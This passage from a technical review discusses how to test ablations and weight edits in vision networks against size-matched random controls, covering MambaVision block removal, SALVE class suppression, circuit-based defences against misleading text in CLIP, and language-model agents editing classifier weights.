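These results don't show that attention itself is fragile, because every attention mixer comes after the Mamba mixers of its stage, so the type of mixer and its depth vary together. Kousar and Zia suggest testing hybrid networks with the two types in varied positions. In DeiT-Small, which has only attention, nulls in the first two layers caused drops of 10.1 and 5.4 points, while those in the other ten caused drops of between 0.4 and 1.6 points. This would fit the greater damage that Morcos and colleagues saw from ablations in early layers, but the perturbations may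 also have differed in size across DeiT-Small's layers.

The effect of removing a block depends on its depth in larger models too. In *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths*, Tomar (2026) skipped one block at a time in the 32-block vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Skipping block 28 lowered accuracy by 0.14 points, while skipping block 15 lowered it by 21.08. On questions that required reading text, skipping block 15 lowered accuracy by 63.82 points.

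Without a size-matched null, the result does not establish that block 15 reads text. Tomar warns against this kind of inference, and the result has at least two other explanations. Block 15 might add an unusually large vector to the residual stream, or reading might be the task most impaired by any disturbance at that depth. The null would have to match the block's whole contribution, because skipping the block removes its MLP as well as its attention.

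### Removing all the mixers of one type

MambaVision-T loses 20.58 points when all six of its attention mixers are removed together, while the losses from removing each one alone add up to only 2.96. For the six Mamba mixers, the joint loss is 3.90 points and the single losses add up to 1.06. If the mixers contributed independently, each joint loss would be about equal to the sum of the single losses.

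Some compounding would occur even if the content of the mixers did not matter, because a network may classify an image correctly by a margin large enough to withstand one perturbation but not six. Group nulls measure this effect by adding a shuffled perturbation at every mixer in the group.

When several blocks are perturbed together, the size of the combined change depends on how far the separate changes point the same way, as it does with sets of units. Shuffling each block's perturbation in its own order destroys any such alignment and may make the group null too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore also ran an aligned null that uses the same order for all the mixers in a stage, which preserves the angles between their perturbations.

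The next table compares group removal with the aligned nulls. Damage is in percentage points, and the last two columns show each group's damage divided by the sum of the corresponding single-block effects.

| Mixers removed | Real damage | Null damage | Real ÷ sum | Null ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, Mamba | 3.90 | 1.80 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-T, attention | 20.58 | 7.81 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
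| MambaVision-S, Mamba | 3.14 | 1.54 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| MambaVision-S, attention | 9.32 | 3.82 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| MambaVision-B, Mamba | 2.42 | 0.40 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-B, attention | 9.10 | 1.10 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

Alignment did matter in MambaVision-T, where the attention null caused a drop of only 4.22 points with independent orders, compared with 7.81 with aligned ones. Even with aligned nulls, 12.77 of the 20.58 points remain as a content effect. The group results are therefore strong evidence that what the mixers compute matters to the network, although removing a single mixer usually gives little sign of this.

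The null adds a disturbance to every mixer's output but leaves the mixer working, so later mixers can still respond to disturbances from earlier ones. Ablating the mixers removes this response. The content effect of a group therefore includes the loss of any ability its members have to compensate for one another.

Kousar and Zia also removed all 66 possible pairs of mixers in MambaVision-T. For nine pairs, removing both mixers did significantly more damage than the sum of their single effects. Each of these pairs consisted of two mixers of the same type, and seven were direct neighbours. The strongest interaction was between the first two attention mixers of the third stage. Removing both caused a drop of about 3.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the sum of their single effects.

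For the four strongest pairs, aligned nulls reproduced most of the compounding, while independent nulls produced almost none. Against the aligned nulls, only the strongest pair had a significant content effect, of 0.84 points. Without them, the researchers would have attributed the compounding in all four pairs to content, when most of it came from two perturbations pushing in similar directions.

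The researchers concluded that mixers compensate for others of the same type and not simply for their neighbours. Neighbouring mixers of different types did not interact significantly, but this evidence is thin because MambaVision-T has only two such pairs within a stage.

### Why removing one block can understate its role

The simplest explanation for the gap between single and group removal is redundancy, which can also hide the role of a single unit. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) reports that runs of neighbouring blocks in DINOv2, DINOv3 and DeiT-III have very similar outputs. This similarity is weak evidence of redundancy if the outputs include the residual stream, because neighbouring blocks share most of it.

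The rest of the network may also respond to a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* traces this response in language models that judge statements true or false. In the intact models, some later components already counteracted an earlier one in proportion to its signal, and this effect shrank when the researchers weakened the signal. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded significantly, and 52 of those counteracted it in this way.

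Suppose a block adds 5 to the score of the correct class and a later counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Removing the block also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by only 3 and the ablation understates the block's direct contribution. Kousar and Zia did not test for counterweights in MambaVision, and their results do not separate this explanation from redundancy.

Results from skipping single blocks are also a poor guide to which blocks can be removed together. In Tomar's experiment, skipping blocks 5 and 28 lowered accuracy by 0.95 points. Adding block 9 to the skipped set increased the drop to 2.97 points, and adding block 3 increased it to 3.72. With eight blocks skipped, accuracy was 72.37% for a set built from single-block scores and 75.91% for a set found by searching over combinations, compared with 83.68% for the intact model. Tomar chose the final set using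 the same questions used to measure its accuracy, so the advantage of the search may be somewhat inflated.

Skipping eight consecutive blocks was much worse. Even the least damaging run of eight left accuracy at 40.98%, below the 46.96% average for three random sets. This fits the idea that neighbouring blocks can partly replace one another, but without a baseline of equal-sized perturbations, it could also reflect aligned perturbations.

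Random sets of blocks test something different from a group null, because they disturb the network at other depths. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that removing a targeted group of layers from the hybrid language model Qwen3.5-0.8B did less damage on average than removing the same number of random layers. The random sets may have included more fragile points, so the result cannot show that the targeted layers computed little of importance.

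### Limits of the shuffled null

Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally have small ones, where they may do unusual harm. This could explain why the shuffled null did so much more damage than the real ablation in DeiT-Small's first layer. The published results for that network's layers use only the shuffled null, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

In MambaVision-T, the sign-flip null, which leaves large values in their usual channels, gives nearly the same result as shuffling. Its average content effect was −0.005 points (90% interval −0.036 to +0.030). Harsh shuffling is therefore unlikely to have created the equivalence result, although the sign-flip null is less sensitive because it repeats half of the real edit.

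A null can also be too mild. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers may be more sensitive to those high-variance directions. A positive content effect would then reflect the usual direction of a block's output rather than its information about a particular image. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that their measure counts sensitive directions as content.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) shows that the choice of random perturbation can affect whether an error looks abnormally harmful. Earlier work had found that the errors of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations with a small number of features, changed GPT-2's predictions far more than random perturbations of equal length. Lee and Heimersheim made the random directions resemble real activations by taking the difference between two activations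 from other texts and scaling it to the same length. These perturbations generally changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoders' errors did, although the match varied between layers.

A similar null for vision would add the difference between a block's outputs on two other images, scaled to the norm of Δ. It would match Δ in size, as the shuffled null does, and stay within directions the block normally uses, as resampling does.

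The near-equivalence in MambaVision-T also depends on the images. Kousar and Zia repeated the test on 10,000 images with added Gaussian noise. The content effect was then +4.07 points for the first Mamba mixer and −4.02 for the first attention mixer of the third stage, although the average was only +0.24. On clean images at a higher resolution, the average content effect was +0.23 points when they recalculated the means for that resolution and almost zero when they reused the old ones. An unsuitable mean adds the same kind of error to the real and null perturbations, which can hide a difference between them.

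The researchers had only one trained network of each size, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also compared content shares with a limit of 0.5, which they set after the main analysis in response to review, and they call this comparison descriptive. The study is a preprint on one family of hybrid networks, but the code is public and the test can be run on other families.

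### A protocol for removing blocks

Kousar and Zia turned their experience into a checklist, which reads as follows in condensed form:

1. Compute the replacement means on images like those in the test, and record how. Recompute them if the resolution or type of image changes, and repeat the analysis without the reference images. In their own data, this changed no effect by more than 0.024 points.
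2. Remove the block and compare the edited and intact networks on the same images.
3. Run a size-matched null with several random orders, and a second kind of null. Report the content effect with a confidence interval and correct for the number of blocks. With one order, the first block of Swin-T had a content effect of +1.65 points, but with ten it had one of +0.32.
4. Compare damage with the relative size of the perturbation to find fragile points.
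5. Test the average content effect against a margin fixed in advance, and also scale the effects by damage, so that a harmless ablation does not pass for one without a content effect.
6. Report accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the correct class. If they disagree, check whether the edit changed confidence.
7. Remove groups and neighbouring pairs, use nulls that preserve alignment, and compare the damage with the sum of single effects.
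8. To test a mechanism inside the blocks, freeze it in all of them together, and confirm on a task known to need the mechanism that freezing can reveal its role.

Each random order used for the nulls requires one more pass through the images. MambaVision-T takes about two minutes to process 50,000 images on an NVIDIA Tesla T4, so ten orders for each of its 12 mixers would take roughly four hours.

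## Suppressing one class or behaviour by editing features and circuits

Researchers can also use edits to test a claim that certain features or connections serve one class or behaviour. They predict that editing these will harm the target and leave everything else intact. A large loss on the target with little loss elsewhere is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because some edits produce this result without any interpretation of the network. The simplest is to lower the bias of one class in the final layer. If the score for "church" is always low enough, the network never predicts "church", and no other class can lose accuracy because the other scores have not changed.

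### Damping a class feature in the final layer

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to help choose which weights to edit. The autoencoder describes activations as a combination of a few features. It learned from the vector that enters the final layer (512 coordinates in a ResNet-18 and 768 in a ViT-B/16). Flovik had fine-tuned both networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

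For each class, Flovik picked the feature with the largest average activation, ignoring its sign. The autoencoder's decoder describes how much each feature contributes to each coordinate of the original vector. If the chosen feature contributes cⱼ to coordinate j, the edit changes the final-layer weight wᵢⱼ from coordinate j to class i as follows:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. For three coordinates with contributions of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, setting α to 1 multiplies the weights by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and setting it to 2 multiplies them by 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

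The multiplier is the same for every class i, so the edit has exactly the same effect as shrinking coordinate j just before an unedited final layer. Although the edit permanently changes the weights, it works like a partial ablation of units with zero as the replacement value. It shrinks each affected coordinate as a whole, including what features other than the chosen one contribute to it.

Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero in both networks. Flovik describes the effects on other classes as minimal and shows them in confusion matrices, but doesn't list the loss for each class. Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points learned different features, yet their suppression curves were nearly identical. The batch size used in fine-tuning mattered more. The edit could suppress every class almost completely when the ResNet-18 had been fine-tuned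 with batches of 8 to 16 images, but could fully suppress only some classes with batches of 64 to 128.

### A rank-one update that needs no features

Flovik compared this edit with an update adapted from ROME, a method for changing facts stored in the middle layers of language models. The adapted version changes the final layer of the ResNet-18 instead. It takes the vector k that enters this layer for one representative church picture, and a list v* of desired class scores. The list keeps the picture's original scores except for "church", which becomes −10. With W as the matrix of final-layer weights, the update is

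W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖²

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, so the church picture gets exactly the desired scores. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it responds to only one direction in its input, the direction of k. For another picture with vector x, the church score changes by

(desired score − original score) × (k · x)/‖k‖²

Suppose the original church score was 9, so the update lowers it by 19. If another church picture has an overlap (k · x)/‖k‖² of 0.8, its church score falls by 15.2. If a golf ball picture has an overlap of 0.3, its church score falls by 5.7, but its golf ball score stays the same.

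The vector that enters the final layer of a ResNet-18 is an average of activations after a ReLU, so its coordinates are never negative and neither is the overlap. The update therefore never raises the church score, and it does not change the other scores, except in Flovik's pseudocode, where the biases cause small changes. Like lowering the bias, the update can hardly reduce accuracy on any other class, whatever the network has learned.

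SALVE and the rank-one update both brought accuracy on churches close to zero and left the other classes largely unaffected, so Flovik concluded that SALVE is competitive with established weight editing. But the rank-one update needs only one picture and no knowledge of features, so matching its results is weak evidence that the autoencoder found meaningful features. Flovik's other baseline, which subtracts a multiple of the same feature's decoder vector from the activations, also gave similar results. Because it uses the same feature as SALVE, it cannot test the choice of feature.

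The low collateral loss is more informative for SALVE than for the rank-one update, because SALVE shrinks coordinates that all ten classes use. If the church edit does not reduce accuracy on golf balls, the golf ball score must either depend mostly on other coordinates or fall by too little to change the prediction.

### The random features missing from SALVE

Flovik does not report editing a random feature. Even so, general damage to the network probably does not explain the Imagenette results, because it would have affected other classes too. The method also worked similarly well on the other classes. If each of those edits left the network able to recognise churches, the features chosen for other classes act as controls for the church feature.

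Without a random feature, however, we cannot tell how much of the loss on churches depends on which feature the edit used. A fair comparison would also match the size of the edit. For a picture with vector x, SALVE removes a vector of length

√(Σⱼ (min(1, α|cⱼ|) × xⱼ)²)

Researchers could draw random features from the same autoencoder and adjust α for each until this length, averaged over church pictures, equals that of the church edit. They could also test whether the autoencoder is needed by shrinking the coordinates that contribute most, on average, to the church score.

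SALVE's measure of how much a class depends on a feature, the critical threshold α_crit, has the same gap. It is the smallest strength at which the class score, excluding its bias, reaches zero. A feature that contributed 0.5 to every coordinate would bring every class score to zero at a strength of 2, even though it had nothing to do with any particular class. A low threshold is therefore evidence of dependence only if random features of similar size have higher thresholds.

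### Finding the connections that carry written text

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, edited connections inside vision transformers. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can change one component's contribution to a single later component without changing its contribution to the others. Each such connection between two components is an edge, and a circuit is a set of edges that is enough to perform a task.

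To find a circuit, the researchers ran the network on pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. For a class such as "zebra", the second picture had the animal removed and the gap filled in. They then went through the edges one at a time. With r_u(x) for what component u adds on the first picture and r_u(x̃) for what it adds on the second, a later component v receives

input to v = Σ (i_uv × r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) × r_u(x̃))

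where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is still in the circuit and 0 if not. If taking out an edge barely affected the target class's score, it stayed out.

In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits containing fewer than 10% of the edges retained nearly perfect accuracy on their class. Like the hognose snake experiment, this test used only images of the class, so it could not detect false positives. Żukowska and colleagues partly addressed this by merging the circuits of two classes and testing whether the merged circuit could distinguish the two classes.

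They suppressed a known weakness of CLIP networks, which sometimes name a word written in a picture instead of the object shown. Each pair consisted of the same picture with and without text, so the circuit contained the edges through which the text changed the answer. The experiments used an OpenCLIP network and 13 words that often misled it.

For each component in the circuit, they averaged the normalised difference between its outputs with and without text to get a direction v for each patch. Their defence then changed an output h to

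h′ = h − α × max(0, h · v/‖v‖²) × v

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along v if that component points towards text. It leaves h unchanged if the component points away from text, and barely changes h if the component is small. The defence may therefore do little harm to pictures without text partly because it changes them less.

### Attack success and accuracy on clean pictures

Żukowska and colleagues measured attack success as the share of altered pictures for which the network's top prediction was the written word. They also measured accuracy on the altered pictures and on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table shows averages over the attack words for three ways of placing the text. The last column is the fall in attack success divided by the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures.

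| Text placement | Attack success | Accuracy, attacked pictures | Accuracy, clean pictures | Fall in attack success per point of clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 30 |
| Several small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 27 |
| Text along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 5 |

The researchers chose the defence strength that cut attack success by 90%, then measured how the defence affected accuracy at that strength. For large text, the defence recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 points of accuracy lost to the attack, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. For text along the border, it recovered less than half of the loss, and clean accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

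Behind these averages, the drop in accuracy on clean pictures varied by word. With text along the border, it ranged from 1.8 points for "orange" to 10.8 for "mask". Some of the spread is noise, since each figure comes from 20 random batches of 128 pictures and has a standard error of about 1 point. With large text, the "orange" defence appeared to raise clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

The clean accuracy figures also average over all ImageNet classes. A loss of 1.2 points could mean that every class lost a little, or that 21 classes of average accuracy fell to zero. Classes in which text is a legitimate clue, such as "menu" and "book jacket", are most at risk. Żukowska and colleagues do not report accuracy on these classes separately, so it is unclear whether the defence removed only the harmful use of text or the ability to use text in general.

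Editing only the connections into early layers substantially lowered attack success. In *Dyslexify* (2025), an earlier defence that ablates attention heads in CLIP, linear probes could identify the written word well only in the second half of the layers. The two results would be compatible if information about the text is first spread over the patch tokens and attention later gathers it in the class token.

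### Random circuits of equal size

Unlike Flovik, Żukowska and colleagues edited random circuits. They applied the same defence to random sets with as many edges as the circuit, and to equally large sets drawn only from outside it. As the defence was strengthened, accuracy fell about as much with random edges as with the circuit, but attack success fell much less. With edges from outside the circuit, attack success sometimes rose, and it fell only once accuracy was deteriorating heavily. The defence's effectiveness therefore depends on which edges it changes. The partial success of the random sets may come from circuit edges included by chance.

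A related test used RoCOCO, a benchmark in which a network matches pictures with captions. Some captions contain added words for dangerous objects, and the error score measures how often these captions rank highly for harmless pictures. The unedited network scored 11.68%. Editing the circuits discovered for three weapon classes lowered the score to 5.15%, 5.69% and 4.86%, while editing random circuits of the same size lowered it to 9.09%, 9.23% and 8.79%. About 40% of the improvement therefore did not require the right circuit. Without the random circuits as a control, the reduction attributed to the discovered circuits would have been 6.0 to 6.8 points instead of 3.5 to 3.9.

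The random circuits match the discovered ones in number of edges, but not necessarily in depth or in the size of the change. An edge that carries little information about text has only a small component along its text direction, so the defence hardly changes it. A size-matched null would edit the same edges as the discovered circuit but shuffle the entries of the vector it subtracts. If attack success fell as much with the null, the network would be sensitive to changes at those edges, but the text direction would not matter.

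In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied icons for abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry". They replaced the MLP blocks with sparse-feature approximations and traced which features contributed to the concept's score. Adding noise to features that carried half of the traced contribution lowered the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh of its original value. A matched random control had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller, which they took as evidence that the size of the perturbation did not explain the drop.

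The strength of this evidence depends on whether the random features received as much noise as the chosen ones. About 95% of the features are inactive on any one picture, so a random set matched only for size would be mostly inactive. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the circuit could be replaced. Keeping the circuit and a small share of the most active features outside it nearly restored the concept's score. A random circuit of the same size did not achieve this, even with all the outside features restored. Both tests measured only the correct concept, so they do not show whether disrupting the circuit for "angry" would also harm recognition of "sad".

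### A form for reporting collateral loss

Suppressing one class is most likely to reduce accuracy on closely related classes, and average accuracy across classes hides this loss. When Flovik repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, one feature responded strongly to babies, boys and girls, and another responded mainly to aquarium fish. Flovik suppressed the aquarium fish feature, which had limited effects on other classes at moderate strengths and larger effects at higher ones. Suppressing the feature shared by babies, boys and girls would have been a harder test.

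Suppose that researchers try to suppress "girl" in such a network. Accuracy on girls falls by 55 points. It also falls by 12 points for babies, 18 for boys, 5 for men and 9 for women, and by an average of 0.2 for the other 95 classes. In this invented example, a report could contain the following figures, with the averages over many random edits for comparison:

| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Chosen feature | Random features, same edit size |
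|---|---|---|
| Girl (target) | 55 | 2 |
| Average of the other 99 classes | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Average of baby, boy, man and woman | 11 | 1.6 |
| Worst-hit class other than girl | 18 (boy) | 7 |
| Target loss per point of average loss | 86 | 1.3 |
| Target loss per point of close-class loss | 5 | 1.3 |

The average loss of 0.64 points would look like a minimal side effect, although the class for boys lost 18 points. The losses for all 100 classes belong in an appendix or data file, so that others can group the classes differently. Noise inflates the loss of the worst-hit class, and random edits also provide a null distribution for that loss.

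Researchers should choose the close classes before the edit, for example from the dataset's own grouping of classes or by how much their circuits overlap with the target class's circuit. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped much more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers, so an edit that suppresses one corgi breed is likely to make the network worse at recognising the other.

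Evaluations need to list gains in accuracy as well as losses, because the two offset each other in an average. Flovik found a feature that responded to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws.

Gains can also hide damage within a single class. Once a network stops predicting "girl", it correctly classifies some boys it used to label as girls. Researchers can estimate this gain by lowering the bias for "girl" until accuracy on girls falls by the same 55 points as under the feature edit. If that raises accuracy on boys by 6 points, while the feature edit lowers it by 18, the edit's estimated damage is 24 points.

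The ratio of target loss to collateral loss becomes unreliable when the collateral loss is close to zero. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against misleading text in five CLIP networks. One version of the paper's own defence raised accuracy by an average of 22.5 points across three sets of attacked pictures and lowered it by 1.0 point on clean pictures. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, raised it by 14.5 points and lowered it by 0.1. The ratios are 22 and 145, so Defense-Prefix scores higher even though it is the weaker defence. Its ratio is also imprecise, because a loss rounded to 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which puts the ratio anywhere between about 97 and 290.

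To compare edits more fairly, researchers can adjust the strength of each until all have the same effect on the target, and then compare the collateral losses. Żukowska and colleagues did this in part by fixing the fall in attack success at 90%. The same rule could apply to random circuits, although some may not reach the target effect at any strength. For those, researchers can plot target loss against collateral loss over the whole range of strengths. They should also report results for each network separately. The version of Liu and colleagues' defence that lost 1.0 point on average lost no more than that in most networks, but it lost 2.9 points in the worst case.

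## Weight edits written by language model agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the edits themselves or wrote formulas that chose them. In November 2026, several groups let language models choose the edits instead. In this method, which researchers call weight-space programming, an agent (a language model that can call software tools) reads a network's activations and weights, rewrites some of the weights and runs the network to check the result, all without gradients. When an edit works, there is often a simpler explanation than that the agent understood how the network computes its answer.

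### Editing classifiers on request

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave agents ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classifiers to edit. The two main agents were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each request was one of three kinds:

- **Relabel a concept:** move a bird species to the other of two classes (the Waterbirds dataset), or move one of CIFAR-100's fine classes to a different one of its 20 superclasses.
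- **Fix a confusion:** correct images of one class that the network mistakes for one other class (CIFAR-100 and Entity-30, a 30-class version of ImageNet).
- **Fix a subgroup:** correct misclassified sketches of one class (PACS, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other styles).

Each request came with support images labelled with the class they should receive, five for relabelling and eight for either kind of fix. It also came with 64 reference images labelled with the network's current predictions, which the edit was supposed to preserve. The agent saw only the network's responses to the images, not the images themselves. It could run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make eight edits. One edit could rewrite the whole final layer, but each read returned at most 512 numbers, too few to copy the network and retrain it elsewhere. The agent knew the network only by a random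 code and had no information about how Ropinski and Kranz had trained it.

They scored each edit on test images that the agent had no access to. For relabelling, success is the share of the concept's images that the edited network puts in the new class, and the side effect is the share of all other images whose prediction changes. For the fixes, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of previously correct images outside the target group that become wrong. In both cases

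net score = success − side effect

Some of the networks had ordinary training, and others had Edit-Ready Training, which rehearses edits while the network learns. It repeatedly computes a small change to the final layer from four images of a concept, applies the change temporarily, and penalises the network if four other images of the concept do not get the new class or if unrelated predictions change. The penalty adjusts the weights in every layer. The rehearsals never included the concepts that the agents later relabelled. The table gives net scores for some of the nine settings and the mean over all nine.

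| Setting | Astra, ordinary | Astra, edit-ready | Opus, ordinary | Opus, edit-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds relabelling, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Waterbirds relabelling, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 relabelling, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Entity-30 confusion fix, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| PACS subgroup fix, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
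| Mean of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Edit-Ready Training helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. An older method, which rehearses gradient steps instead, reached means of 0.71 and 0.68, not significantly lower than those of Edit-Ready Training.

### Good net scores from harmful edits

The net score is the success rate on the few images with the confusion minus the side-effect rate on the many other images. On the Entity-30 fix, special training raised Opus's success rate from 45% to 77% and the side-effect rate from 1.4% to 3.2%. If a test set contained 100 images with the confusion and 6,000 others that the network classified correctly, an edit with the higher rates would correct 77 images and break 192, yet its net score would be 0.74. In the experiment, overall accuracy fell by 2.4 points for edit-ready networks and 1.0 point for ordinary ones, although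 a fix without side effects would have raised it.

On Waterbirds, even a useless edit can score well because there are only two classes. Suppose an agent raises the bias of the target class until the network always predicts it. Success is then 100%, and the side effect is the share of other images that the network previously assigned to the other class. If that share is 30%, the net score is 0.70, and a request in the opposite direction would score 0.30. With equal numbers of requests in each direction, this edit would average 0.50, and neither agent scored higher than that on ordinary Waterbirds networks. The agents' edits were much less destructive (Opus's lowered the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy by about 5 points), but the net score alone does not show this difference. With 20 equally common classes, always predicting the target would score only about 0.05.

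### Almost every edit changed the final layer

In a small pre-study, Ropinski and Kranz found that over 90% of Opus's edits changed weights in the final layer. They found the same pattern in the main experiment, where Astra changed final-layer weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. Only 4 of Astra's attempts and 14 of Opus's changed anything earlier in the network, and 17 of those 18 altered a batch-normalisation shift just before the last ReLU of a ResNet-18.

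The final layer computes the class scores Wf(x) + b from a vector of features f(x). Opus typically made a rank-one change to W that was confined to the rows of two classes, the source class y and the target class t. The simplest edit of this kind is

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

where e_t and e_y select the two rows, d is a direction among the features and β sets the strength. This adds βd to the target row and subtracts it from the source row. The target score rises by β(d · f(x)) and the source score falls by the same amount. An image moves from y to t if 2β(d · f(x)) is larger than the gap between the two scores and no third class scores higher.

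An agent therefore needs only a direction along which the concept's features are large and those of other images are small to succeed. Subtracting the average features of the reference images from those of the support images gives a good candidate. Opus apparently did something similar. Its edits included, on average, 3.2 to 4.5 of the eight features that differed most between the concept and the reference images, depending on the setting, compared with 0.1 to 1.4 expected by chance. In eight of the nine settings, its edits also closely resembled those given by a simple formula based on this difference (mean cosine similarity 0.72 to 0.93 over the weights it changed).

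A successful edit may therefore show only that the features separate the concept from other images. Making such an edit somewhat resembles fitting a new linear classifier to the network's last layer of features, which requires no knowledge of how earlier layers produced them. The effect of Edit-Ready Training also suggests this. Opus made the same kind of edit in ordinary and edit-ready networks, but on Waterbirds with ResNet-18 its median change to the weights was about five times larger in the ordinary ones. The training changed how well the features separated concepts, and the agent's score rose with that separation.

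Opus's edits for the Entity-30 fix, however, resembled neither the difference-based formula nor a gradient step (cosines of 0.38 and 0.40), so it is less clear how Opus chose them. They were still rank-one changes to the final layer, so they are no better evidence that it understood an internal mechanism.

The edits would be better evidence about the agents if scripted or random edits did worse. Ropinski and Kranz ran scripted edits, but only to tune the training methods and choose which to compare. They report no score for a random edit.

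On ordinary ResNet-18 networks, six scripts averaged 0.36 on Waterbirds, close to the agents' 0.40 and 0.41. On CIFAR-100 they averaged 0.36 to 0.38, while the agents scored 0.64 and 0.68. On edit-ready Waterbirds networks that had rehearsed the species in question, the scripts averaged 0.76, Opus 0.72 and Astra 0.57. These comparisons are rough because the scripts edited different trained networks from the agents, some scripts were probably much weaker than others, and two used the rules that Edit-Ready Training rehearses. Still, they suggest that the agents added a good deal on CIFAR-100 and little on Waterbirds.

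### Random controls for a rank-one edit

An obvious null shuffles the entries of d, which keeps the size of the weight change the same. Suppose an image of the concept has features (2, 0, 1), d = (1, 0, 0) and β = 1. The real edit raises the target score by 2. If the shuffled direction is (0, 1, 0), the null changes the weights by the same amount but leaves the image's target score unchanged, because the image's second feature is zero. Unlike a change to activations, a change to weights has no effect until the features multiply it.

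The real edit would beat this null just by having an effect. To also match the effect, a researcher could shuffle d to (0, 0, 1) and double it. The target score then rises by 2 again, but the weight change is twice as large, and this larger change might be why the null does more harm elsewhere. The next table adds a second image with features (0, 1, 2), which is unrelated to the concept and whose prediction should not change.

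| Direction | Norm of the weight change | Target score, concept image | Target score, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: (1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | +2 | 0 |
| Matched for weight norm: (0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | +1 |
| Matched for effect: (0, 0, 2) | 2.83 | +2 | +4 |
| Matched for both: (0.80, 0.45, 0.40) | 1.41 | +2 | +1.25 |

The direction in the last row comes from a general recipe. Let u be the average feature vector of the support images, scaled to length one, and let a = d · u. Then take

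d′ = a × u + √(‖d‖² − a²) × v

where v is a random vector of length one at right angles to u. This null has the same weight norm as the real edit and moves the scores of the support images by the same average amount. Success on those images is therefore largely built in, and the comparison has to rest on new images of the concept and on side effects. In the table, the real edit leaves the unrelated image alone while the null raises its target score by 1.25.

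A ResNet's final features are never negative, so a null with only positive entries tends to raise the target score on almost every image, much as a higher bias would. A bias change just large enough to move the support images would also be a useful baseline. An edit that outperforms all of these nulls has a direction specific to the concept, but this is evidence only about the final features.

Some studies of language models have included random controls for agents' edits. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes one control that edits random columns of the same weight matrices and another that edits the agent's columns in a random direction. Using both on Opus's edits would separate the effect of which features Opus chose from the effect of the values it wrote to them.

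*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a test of an agent's weight edit on 48 mathematics questions. The edited model answered 20 correctly after the agent's edit and 10 after an edit of equal norm in a random direction orthogonal to the agent's. Removing the agent's direction left 4 correct answers, and reversing it left none. But one random direction is too few to show how unusual the agent's direction is.

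### Search or understanding

An agent can also find a good edit by trying several and keeping the best. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from this kind of search. A random baseline therefore needs the same number of attempts as the agent. *Self-WSP* (2026) has language models edit their own weights and compares them with a random search that makes the same number of valid edits per round.

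Repeated edits seem to explain only a little of agents' success in image classifiers. When Ropinski and Kranz allowed Opus a single edit on Waterbirds, its net score was 0.10 lower than with eight (p = 0.08). Opus could still run the network 20 times before making that edit. A stricter test, from *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), requires the agent to submit an edit based only on the code and weights before it runs the network. The agent must then predict the result of every run, so researchers can compare its explanation with what happened.

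Agents may also rely on what they remember about public datasets. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network as text, after moving the four vehicle classes to different output positions. Opus 5.5 did the arithmetic on the weights correctly and grouped those four outputs together, but every class pair it named was wrong because it assumed the dataset's usual label order.

### Blind repair of known faults

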